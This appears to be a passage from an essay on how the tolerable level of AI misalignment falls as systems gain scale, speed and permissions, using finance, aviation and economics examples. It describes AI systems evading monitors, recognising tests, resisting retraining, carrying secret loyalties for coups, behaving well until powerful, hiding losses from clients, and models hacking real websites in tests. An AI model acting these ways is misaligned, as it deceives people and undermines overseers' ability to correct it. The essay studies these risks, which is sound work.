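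Comparing 60 hours with two years exaggerates the difference, because the reviewers weren't working on HAWK full-time, and the model ran as several agents in parallel with occasional human guidance. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools instead of inventing new mathematics. Human experts could plausibly have found it, so two years without a known flaw was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The flaw harmed no users because HAWK was still only a candidate for a US standard.

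A second result in Anthropic's account is better evidence of how long correction takes. Mythos took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, though they weren't experts in cryptography and specialists might have been quicker. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

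When an agent produces results faster than people can check them, mistakes take longer and longer to correct. Suppose an agent produces one result a week and a team takes four weeks to check each one. After a year, the team has checked 13 of the 52 results, and checking the rest would take another three years. People who started using the newest result right away would rely on it for those three years before the team found any flaw in it.

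Google's programmers face a similar problem. AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which human developers then review, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. AI also helped Google complete a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Suppose a job used to take six days to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to one day, review grows from a quarter of the total time to two-thirds, and managers have a stronger reason to cut the review.

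In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). That share is fairly reassuring, but if a company made 10,000 changes a week, the other 12% would be 1,200 changes without such help. The figure also doesn't measure how much code humans review, since someone can steer an agent by describing a task without ever reading its code, or carefully review code they did nothing to steer. The share may soon change. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

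None of these figures measures how well people review what they see. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues studied code changes that AI agents proposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They found that rejection was more strongly linked to complexity and wordiness, such as long titles, than to explicit security terms. Complicated changes deserve suspicion, but reviewers who judge this way might approve a short, tidy change with a serious flaw.

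### Automatic limits

One reply to Wiener is that people don't have to react quickly if they set limits in advance and let a machine enforce them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from markets. After the Flash Crash, US regulators began testing five-minute pauses in any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the market-wide halts of March 2020 and concluded that they appeared to have calmed trading without doing harm.

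A limit still has to be well chosen. The US already had market-wide halts in 2010, but Duffy notes that the Dow Jones index would have had to fall 20% to trigger one at that time of day, and it fell just under 10%. A pause can also be too short. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but might not be long enough after major news.

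An automatic limit has to be based on something measurable, such as spending or the number of files an agent deletes, so it is much harder to set one for flattery or subtly bad advice. The limit also needs a safe way to stop the activity. Pausing a futures market for five seconds does little harm, but an agent that shuts down halfway through transferring a hospital's records could do more harm than one that finishes the job.

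### Releasing in stages

Developers can also limit harm by giving a system to a few users first. Suppose a full release would cause 1,000 failures an hour, people notice the flaw after 50 failures, and they need another seven hours to understand it, decide what to do and stop it. The full release causes 7,050 failures. If 1% of users have the system, people take five hours to notice the flaw instead of three minutes, but the total is only 120.

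A small release is less useful for finding rare flaws. If a full release would cause one failure a day, a month-long trial with 1% of users has about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one. The early users also need to resemble the later ones. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google gave the model to trusted cybersecurity defenders before developers, businesses and consumers. Security specialists may be good at spotting dangerous hacking abilities, but they could easily miss a flaw that appears only when someone asks for advice about a divorce.

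Knight had installed its new code in stages too, a few servers at a time over several days. But the trading programme that used the code didn't start until 1 August, so the faulty server couldn't fail during the earlier stages.

### Using AI to review AI

AI reviewers could help people notice and understand flaws sooner, because they can work as fast as the agents they check. Anthropic's account gives some reason for both hope and caution. Mythos built an end-to-end test of the HAWK attack, which helped convince the researcher that the attack worked. But one Mythos agent had earlier dismissed the attack's key idea as infeasible, and the idea survived only because another agent kept working on it.

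Suppose an AI reviewer blocks 90% of an agent's harmful actions before they take effect, and people stop the rest after eight hours. If the blocked actions are as harmful on average as the others, the reviewer cuts total harm to a tenth, so people can tolerate an agent whose unreviewed actions would do ten times as much harm. If the agent's owner then runs it ten times as fast, that extra tolerance disappears, because the agent can take ten times as many harmful actions in the same eight hours.

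The 90% figure could also include a type of flaw that the AI reviewer never catches. A reviewer that catches every instance of nine equally common types and no instance of a tenth would still have a 90% success rate, but it would give people no extra protection against the tenth. Models often share errors, so the reviewer may well miss the same flaw the agent missed. AI review is therefore most useful when people can test the result without trusting the reviewer, for example by checking whether an attack recovers a key. They can then spend more time on work that has no such test.

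## Finding which human checks still hold

People can tolerate slow correction if something else limits the harm in the meantime. A *check* is anything outside an agent's own values that limits the harm the agent does. Employers, courts and sceptical spouses all check the financial adviser, as do unplanned limits such as her need for sleep.

| Check | How it limits a person | Does it limit AI systems in 2026? | What would remove it |
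|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's cooperation | Big plans need helpers, who can refuse or report them | Largely, because people still run the data centres and do most physical work | AI systems and robots that can do the helpers' jobs |
| Law and punishment | People fear fines, lawsuits and prison | Indirectly, through the companies that build and use the systems | Systems with no owner that a court can find |
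| Rivals | Competitors and opponents resist or expose wrongdoing | Yes, because several companies have models of similar strength | One system far ahead of the others, or rivals with the same flaw |
| Reputation | People avoid those who have treated others badly | Partly, because users can abandon a model | Flaws that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Limited time and energy | One person can do only so much in a day | Weakly, through the cost and supply of computing | Cheaper and more plentiful computing |
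| Death | It ends even an absolute ruler's power | Partly, because developers retire models, but stored copies don't age | Copies outside the developer's control, or successors with the same flaw |

Law, rivals and reputation can fail together because they all depend on someone noticing the harm. Suppose each stops 90% of harmful acts. If they failed independently, only one act in 1,000 would get past all three. But if 5% of harmful acts go unnoticed, at least 50 in 1,000 will get through, however strict the courts are.

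### Needing other people's help

People who want to do something terrible on a large scale usually need help. Askell and Carlsmith apply this to illegitimate power grabs, which have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. If enough of these people refuse, the attempt fails. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those who might refuse.

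Claude's constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs. Claude should refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

Copies of one model are a weaker check on a coup than the same number of soldiers, because the copies will probably all make the same choice. Suppose a coup needs at least 500 of 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 40% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them obey is less than one in a billion. If the plotters instead use 1,000 copies of a model with the same 40% chance of obeying, and the copies all decide alike, the chance is 40%. To protect people as well as those soldiers do, the model would need less than a one-in-a-billion chance of obeying. Real soldiers influence each other, and many have gone along with atrocities,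 so the true difference is smaller. But a model still has to refuse much more reliably than a typical soldier to provide the same protection.

A plotter can also keep rewording a request. If a model refuses 99.9% of the time and its answers to different wordings are independent, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. If the plotter approached 1,000 officers instead, at least one would probably report the plot. A developer can watch for repeated attempts, unless the plotter works for the developer or has stolen a copy of the model.

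A model may not know what it is helping with. A soldier can see the crowd, but a copy that draws up a duty roster may not know that other copies are planning arrests. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude often has little context and can't always verify what people tell it or consult a trusted colleague, so they want it to raise concerns or decline rather than take more drastic action on its own.

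Refusal has risks too. A model that wrongly judged an elected government's order to be illegitimate could obstruct the government, and would then be exercising power of its own. Askell and Carlsmith suggest asking whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts and voters, and acts openly. They admit they have no full solution, since legitimate governments may sometimes need to develop dangerously powerful capabilities.

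Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) raises the same concern about replacing people who might refuse, and adds two others. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems before others use them, and a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. A model's willingness to refuse offers little protection against a secret loyalty, because the model could refuse everyone except its hidden master. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend auditing for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful systems among several groups.

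The need for human help also limits an AI system that seeks power for itself, because people supply its electricity and repairs. But the system might pay or deceive people who don't know who they are working for, so this check could weaken well before robots can do all the physical work.

### Punishment, competition and reputation

Punishment deters people who expect to get caught and have something to lose. A fraud that brings in £10,000 is a bad bet if it carries a 10% chance of a £200,000 fine. A fine won't deter an AI system unless the system cares about it, so the law mainly has to deter the company behind the system. This can work because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for flaws before release. But no company can pay more than it has. If a system could cause £100 billion of damage and its owner is worth £1 billion, the owner stands to lose only 1% of the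 cost of the worst case.

Rival developers can expose each other's failures and win over dissatisfied customers, and dividing power among them keeps any one set of values from dominating. Competition offers less protection when the developers' models share a blind spot, as models from different companies often do.

Reputation is, in one respect, a stronger check on a model than on a person. If one copy of a model gives terrible advice, people have good reason to distrust every copy, whereas a human adviser's clients may blame only her. Reputation fails as a check when users like the flaw, as they did in OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o.

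### Time, energy and death

To manipulate 10,000 people at an hour each, an adviser would have to work full-time for about five years, and she might well get bored or change her mind before she finished. Ten thousand copies of a model could do it in an hour, if someone supplied the computing power.

Developers currently replace most models long before a typical ruler would die, but replacement helps only if the new model lacks the old one's flaw. The new model can inherit the flaw if the company trains it partly on the old model's answers or lets the old model help design it.

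### When leaders die in office

Economists have used rulers' deaths to measure how much the other checks matter. Comparing growth under different leaders can be misleading, because a bad economy may force a leader out. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000 of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. They compared each country's average growth in the five years before the death with its average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

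Growth varies a lot by chance, so they tested whether it changed more than usual when a leader died. In their model, the variance of the change in growth is

2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ),

where σ is the random yearly variation in growth, T is the number of years on each side of the death, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. θ is the effect on yearly growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better. With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5, chance alone gives a variance of 14.4. The actual variance was 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5. If ρ is 0, θ must be about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make a country roughly 16% richer after a decade.

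Jones and Olken estimated an effect of 2.1 points for the 29 autocrats in their sample and detected none for the 22 democratic leaders. The effect was especially strong for the nine autocrats whose countries had no political parties, but was not detectable for the 15 whose countries had them. In Mozambique, one of their most dramatic cases, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who ran a one-party state, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

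These groups are small, and finding an effect in one but not the other doesn't prove that they differ. Growth also didn't improve on average when leaders died. Weak checks made both good and bad leaders matter more, and Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful policies in China as well as Machel's disastrous ones.

The formula also applies to replacing an AI model. If ρ is close to 1, the successor is much like its predecessor, so replacing the old model changes little.

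A ruler's death can also restore other checks. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, since luck partly determines which attempts succeed. On average, successful assassinations of autocrats led to lasting moves towards democracy.

### Later tests of the leader effect

Berry and Fowler (*Leadership or luck?*, 2021) tested the result with a different method, using data from 1876 to 2010. They measured how closely changes in growth matched leaders' terms, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times and measured again each time. The real order fitted better than all but three of the shuffled ones. Their estimate of the effect, 1.5 points, was almost identical to the earlier one. They found little evidence of an effect in countries that were always democracies, some evidence in permanent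 autocracies, and strong evidence in countries that had switched.

They suggest the democratic result could also arise because democracies consistently choose good leaders, so that replacing one with another makes little difference even if leadership matters. An AI developer could do something similar by releasing only models that pass strict tests, but this protects people by selecting the agent rather than by limiting what it can do.

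Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance, and none that mayors affect their cities' economies or crime rates. But they found that sports coaches had large effects, even though teams can fire them at almost any time. A coach can choose the line-up without anyone's approval, so the threat of losing the job later may restrain an agent less than having to persuade other people before acting.

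It is much harder to tell whether a particular leader is good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions to economic growth of 650 leaders who had served at least three years, and couldn't distinguish 93% of those contributions from zero. Its best method shrinks a leader's apparent effect by a factor of about six, so if a country grows 3 percentage points faster than expected under a new president, the best estimate of the president's contribution is about half a point. The paper found that leader quality varies more in autocracies than in democracies. An earlier version, *Shrinking dictators*, had found effects at least as large in democracies, so this difference is sensitive to method.

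Weak checks may also lower average growth. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes, where power rests mainly with one leader. Dictatorships with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. The same conditions might cause both personal rule and slow growth, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the evidence from the timing of leaders' deaths. But it fits Jones and Olken's result about political parties, and suggests that even an autocrat does less damage when other people can say no.

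None of these studies separates a leader's values from their skill. A kind but incompetent president would count as a bad leader, so the evidence is about leaders' flaws in general, not just misalignment.

### Does power change an agent or reveal it?

Power might change people, making a decent official cruel or careless, or it might only free them to act on flaws that other people used to restrain. If power only reveals flaws, an agent's misalignment stays the same after a promotion, and people could in principle measure it beforehand. If power changes values, misalignment grows with the agent's position and early test results go out of date.

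Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted how economic growth changed after the leader's death, for autocrats or for leaders in general. If power slowly corrupted leaders, growth should have improved most after the deaths of those who had ruled longest. The finding is therefore evidence against slow corruption, but it is weak evidence. A leader might change within weeks of taking office, or become crueller without slowing growth, and the benefits of experience could mask the harm from growing corruption.

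Ruthless people may also be more likely to seek power. Jones and Olken found signs of a stronger effect among autocrats who had seized power than among those who had gained it in other ways, but the comparison is inconclusive because each group had only 13 leaders.

Using an AI model doesn't in itself change its parameters, so power can't corrupt it in quite the way it might corrupt a person. But its behaviour still depends on its situation. A language model has learned from human writing how powerful people often behave, and one that is considerate as an assistant might act differently when it runs a company. Testing it as an assistant would then be a poor way to predict how it would behave as an executive, even though its parameters were the same.

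### Permissions grow with ability

An AI system's owner has good reasons to give it power, so the system may not need to seize it. According to Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, people now limit what AI systems can do and check their work, especially where mistakes would be serious. As the systems improve, owners will probably give them more work and wider permissions and supervise them less, because this will be very productive as long as nothing goes wrong.

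Suppose an AI system handles 300 payments of up to £100 under supervision and makes no mistakes. Its owner can be about 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than 1% of such payments, an expected loss of at most £1 per payment. If the owner then lets it make payments of up to £100,000 without review, the same 1% could mean an expected loss of up to £1,000 per payment. The record is also poor evidence that the system wouldn't steal large sums, since it never had the chance.

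Refusing to widen permissions also has a downside. A more capable system usually makes fewer unintentional mistakes, and a hospital that checked every line of the system's work might treat fewer patients. Redwood Research's argument supports reassessing a system whenever its permissions change, but it doesn't support freezing those permissions.

Redwood Research has also roughly guessed what the total risk would be if developers made no special effort to reduce it. Systems that made AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for systems that made research ten times as fast, and to 25% for those just able to automate it fully. These guesses concern egregious misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them, so they don't apply to a flaw like the adviser's. They also don't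 show how quickly tolerance shrinks, because the hundredfold rise combines wider permissions with greater ability to do harm and a higher chance of severe misalignment.

### Checks that no person faces

A firm that wants to hire an adviser can interview her for a few hours and call her former employers. Before releasing a model, an AI developer can test it in thousands of invented situations, including some where it seems to have a chance to steal. The developer can also rerun any of them with one detail changed, whereas economists can't rerun Mozambique's history with a different president. But as models get better at recognising tests, good results become weaker evidence of how they will behave after release.

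Developers can also inspect a model by reading its written reasoning and studying its internal activity, which no employer can do with a job applicant. Redwood Research expects substantially lower risk if models continue to reason in text that people can follow. It thinks severe misalignment is more likely to go unnoticed if more of the reasoning becomes opaque.

A developer that finds a flaw can retrain the model or withdraw it. Retraining is imprecise and can introduce new flaws, but an employer can't directly adjust a human adviser's values at all. Withdrawal can be quick, as it was with GPT-4o, but it gets harder as people come to depend on a system. If a hospital group would lose £1 million a day without its AI system, its managers may well keep using it despite a flaw that costs £200,000 a day. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't withdraw the copies other people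 have downloaded.

Retraining and withdrawal also only work if the model doesn't resist them. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning, because training may have left it with harmful values or mistaken beliefs. They distinguish this from blind obedience, since Claude can still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong.

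This arrangement is weaker when the danger comes from the people in charge. A general can't quickly retrain an army that refuses to fire on a crowd, but whoever controls a model's training might be able to remove its willingness to refuse. Askell and Carlsmith's rule wouldn't require Claude to accept oversight by a group planning a coup, because that oversight wouldn't be legitimate. But a model may not be able to tell who is retraining it or why. Stopping a plot inside an AI company would therefore also depend on employees refusing to run the training, and on auditors, courts and rival companies finding out in time.

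## Adding up the factors to set a tolerance

An assessor who has estimated an agent's scale, its speed and the checks on it can combine the figures into a rough tolerance. In the simplest model,

expected loss = N × d × T × p × h × u.

N is the number of copies, d is how many decisions each makes in a day, and T is the number of days until people correct a flaw. The chance that the flaw changes a decision is p, the average harm of a changed decision is h, and u is the share of those harms that no check catches. For a loss limit of ℓ, the tolerated chance is

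p = ℓ / (N × d × T × h × u).

In this model, p stands in for misalignment. It measures how often a flaw matters, so an agent with very odd values could still have a low p if those values rarely affected its work.

The table compares a human adviser with an AI adviser. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day, all copies | 20 | 1 billion |
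| Days to correction | 365 | 3 |
| Harm per changed decision | £100 | £100 |
| Share of harms no check catches | 20% | 50% |
| Limit on expected loss | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Tolerated chance that the flaw changes a decision | about 0.7% | about 7 in a billion |

At these limits, the human's flaw changes about 50 decisions in a year and the AI's changes about 20 in three days. In both cases about ten harms get past the checks, which costs £1,000. But the AI makes 3 billion decisions in three days and the human makes only 7,300 in a year, so the AI's tolerance is about a million times smaller. The AI's weaker checks account for a factor of only 2.5 in that difference. If its flaw were corrected after a year instead of three days, its tolerance would be another 120 times smaller.

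### Benefits grow with scale too

The obvious objection is that the AI adviser also does far more good. If each decision brings a client £5 on average, the AI produces £15 billion of benefits in three days. A £1,000 limit would forbid it over an expected loss of £2,000, which no sensible regulator would do.

It seems fairer to allow both advisers the same loss per decision. The human's limit of £1,000 over 7,300 decisions comes to about 14p each. For the AI, the tolerated chance is then

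£0.137 / (£100 × 0.5) ≈ 0.27%,

which is only 2.5 times stricter than the human's. The number of decisions cancels out, and so does the correction time. The AI would cause an expected loss of about £411 million before anyone corrected it, but people might reasonably accept that in return for £15 billion.

If harms are small, repairable and additive, a system that makes a billion decisions needs to be only slightly better than a person who makes 20. Tolerance falls steeply with scale only when at least one of these conditions fails.

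Harms can be worse when they arrive together. Suppose each AI adviser manages one client's holding in the same fund, and a flaw sometimes makes it sell by mistake. The client then loses £100, plus 1p for every adviser that sells that day, because the sales push the price down. People will accept an average loss of £1 per client per day.

| Clients | Tolerated chance if advisers err independently | Tolerated chance if they always err together |
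|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.62% | 0.01% |

The total loss people accept grows with the number of clients, but the tolerance for a million advisers that err together is about 100 times lower than for 150. When all million sell at once, each client loses £10,100 and the total is about £10 billion. Even if the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, the tolerated chance for a million clients is about 0.09%.

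Measuring harm as an average loss per decision makes sense when later gains can make up for earlier losses, but they can't when the harm is irreversible. If each decision carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster that ends everything, an adviser who makes 20 decisions a day for 40 years has a 0.03% chance of causing it. A system that makes a billion decisions a day has a 63% chance of causing it on the first day, which would also eliminate the benefits expected from every later day.

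Some limits are absolute and don't grow with use. If the AI adviser's owner has £100 million to compensate clients, it can't cover an expected loss of £411 million, so the tolerated chance falls from 0.27% to 0.07%. If the AI then makes ten times as many decisions, the tolerated chance falls by another factor of ten.

**Greater harm per decision.** If people give the AI more important work, so that a changed decision costs £100,000 instead of £100, a limit of 14p per decision allows only about a three-in-a-million chance.

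### How aviation sets its limits

Aircraft makers already work with probability limits that fall as the harm from a failure grows. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by severity and gives each class an acceptable average probability.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
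| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the acceptable probability by a factor of 100. If the harm also rose a hundredfold at each step, from £1,000 for a minor failure to £1 billion for a catastrophic one, the expected loss p × h from the loss model would be £1 per flight hour for every severity class.

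The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at the one-in-a-billion limit. Aircraft systems caused roughly four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, so they divided one in 10 million by 100, which gives each failure a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

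A rate per flight hour lets total risk grow with the amount of flying, which supports the objection that benefits should count. But the FAA also describes a catastrophic failure as one that nobody expects to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of a given type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would log 90 million hours, so a failure at the limit of one per billion hours has about a 9% chance of occurring. An AI system that made a billion decisions a day would average one catastrophic failure a day at a rate of one per billion decisions. Keeping the chance of such a failure to about 9% over a year would require a rate of about one in 4 trillion decisions.

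### Why testing can't yet confirm such rates

To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p independent trials without a failure, because a system that failed at rate p would pass that many only about 5% of the time. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars, with the multiplier (the 3 in 3/p) ranging from 2.99 for 95% confidence to 9.21 for 99.99%.

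| Limit to confirm | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser, 0.7% | 440 | 1,300 |
| AI adviser with a limit per decision, 0.27% | 1,100 | 3,400 |
| AI adviser with a £1,000 limit, 7 in a billion | 450 million | 1.4 billion |
| Catastrophic failure in aviation, 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 9.2 billion |

An AI adviser that makes a billion decisions a day could produce 450 million answers in about 11 hours, but judging them at a minute each would take more than 4,000 person-years. An AI grader would be faster, but if it missed half the bad answers, testers would need twice as many trials. If it shared the adviser's flaw, no number of trials would be enough.

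Even a system that meets the limit may fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes tests that control the risks of both approving a bad system and rejecting a good one, but these need more data. It also notes that collecting enough labelled cases usually takes a long time, and that existing test cases often don't match the conditions in which the system will operate.

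Testing for a known flaw takes far fewer trials when the test is designed to trigger it. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gives the example of a bug that appears in 1% of runs. A programmer needs 458 clean runs to be 99% confident of having fixed it, but only 13 if a special test makes the bug appear 30% of the time. An AI developer could similarly test for flattery with questions that invite it, but such tests are little help in finding flaws nobody has thought of.

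Aviation doesn't confirm its rates by flight testing either. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), tests before certification might provide the equivalent of 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may eventually make 100 million to a billion. Certifiers can start with enough confidence to cover a small fleet for six months, then use that experience to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly argues that good prior reasons to trust a self-driving car could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

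AI developers can borrow this approach up to a point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats experience with Claude Opus 4.5 as partial evidence about its successor, Opus 4.6, because the two models are fairly similar. This kind of evidence is weaker when a new model is much more capable than the last, which is also when the tolerance for misalignment is likely to be lower.

Combining several safeguards is another way to support a very low failure rate. The FAA doesn't accept a design in which any single failure is catastrophic, and it says calculation alone generally can't show that a failure is improbable enough. Suppose an AI system can cause a disaster only if three independent safeguards all fail, each with a chance of one in 1,000. The combined chance is one in a billion, and testers can check each safeguard with about 3,000 trials instead of running 3 billion on the whole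 system. But if one case in 100,000 defeats all three for the same reason, the true rate is about 10,000 times the calculated one, and 3,000 trials have only a 3% chance of including such a case.

### How developers decide what risk is acceptable

AI developers rarely state limits in this form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they mostly use capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards) as a proxy for risk. These thresholds omit much of what sets the tolerance, because equally capable systems can differ greatly in how much work they do and how closely people watch them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that many thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, are too vague to enforce consistently.

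One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to stopping development if a model would uniquely enable one of its threat scenarios and nothing can mitigate the risk. Below that threshold, the company weighs risks against benefits.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes closer to the loss model. As *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, it defines misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards don't prevent. It then divides the main part of this risk by type of misalignment and treats each part as

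chance of occurring × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not mitigated.

These terms correspond roughly to p, h and u. For misalignment it already knows about, Anthropic rates the chance high and the other two terms low. For unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, it rates the chance very low but is less confident that safeguards would prevent the harm.

The number of decisions matters to the argument even though it has no term of its own. Anthropic expects that a model trying to do serious harm would usually need many attempts, which would give monitors many chances to catch it. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one in 20. This is a reason not to assume that more activity always means more danger. But having many chances helps less if the attempts are similar, because a monitor that misses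 one may miss them all, and it doesn't help if the first successful attempt does irreversible harm.

The larger difference is that Anthropic gives its ratings in words. Two "low" terms multiply to 1% if low means 10%, but to one in a million if it means 0.1%. According to the February report, Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and at other times reasons informally. Verbal ratings may be the honest choice when nobody has good figures, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a risk has crossed a limit.

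In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". By August, it had raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than its best public model, but that the company was not slowing development broadly.

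Outside reviewers have questioned the reasoning behind some of these ratings. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the evaluation organisation METR, covers a different part of the February report and concludes that the report doesn't adequately support its rating of very low. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the August formula as true by definition but doubts its usefulness, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. The same criticism applies to the loss model. He also points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during some tests and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found these incidents, he says, only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. An estimate of the share of harm that safeguards prevent is hard to trust if the people making it may not know about some of the failures.

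Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. An earlier version committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development.

This is the objection about benefits in another form, and it has some force, but it can also justify a large total risk. Suppose five developers each add a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each decides that its own 1% is acceptable because the others will go ahead regardless. Together they create a risk of about 5%, which perhaps none of them would have accepted as a limit for the whole industry. The policy partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic to report absolute risk as well as its own contribution.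 If Anthropic's case relies heavily on comparison with competitors, the board and an oversight trust must both approve the report.

In one respect, Anthropic's reasoning closely matches the idea of a shrinking tolerance. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed errors in how it had trained, monitored, tested and secured Mythos Preview. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

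### Where the model goes wrong

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose 90% of changed decisions cost £10 each and checks catch all of them, while the other 10% cost £910 each and checks catch none. The average harm is £100 and checks miss 10% of cases, so multiplying them gives a loss of £10 per changed decision, but the true figure is £91. An assessor can reduce this error by calculating the loss separately for each kind of harm, as aviation does with its classes of severity.

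Correction time also depends on p, because people take longer to notice a rarer flaw. Suppose people notice the AI adviser's flaw only after it has changed 40 decisions, and then stop it at once. With £100 of harm per decision and half of it uncaught, the loss is £2,000. If the flaw were ten times rarer, those 40 decisions would take ten times as long to accumulate, but the loss would be the same. Lowering p therefore keeps the loss within £1,000 only if the flaw becomes so rare that people retire the system before they would have noticed it.

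The inputs are uncertain too. If an assessor could be wrong by a factor of three about each of five inputs, the answer could be off by a factor of 243 in the worst case. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and a typical error is closer to a factor of 12. The estimate can still be useful when the result is far from the limit. An agent whose flaw seems 1,000 times too common is probably unacceptable even after allowing for such errors, but one that seems to be within the limit by a factor of two might actually exceed it.

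A more serious problem is that stronger optimization can change what the flaw does. An adviser who wants to please her clients may avoid telling them bad news. A much more capable system with the same aim might discover that it can keep clients happier by altering their account statements to hide losses. The figure of £100 per decision would no longer apply. The estimate of how much harm checks catch would also fail, because clients rely on those statements to notice a problem. Pan's larger driving agents changed similarly when they stopped merging and blocked the slip road. The harm of any single choice would have a ceiling if the system's values were close to people's at every possible outcome, but tests of a weaker system can't establish that they are.

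The model also treats p as a fixed chance, as if a flaw struck at random. If an agent behaved well only until it had the power to do serious harm, an assessor who put its perfect record into the formula would conclude that it was safe to give the agent that power.
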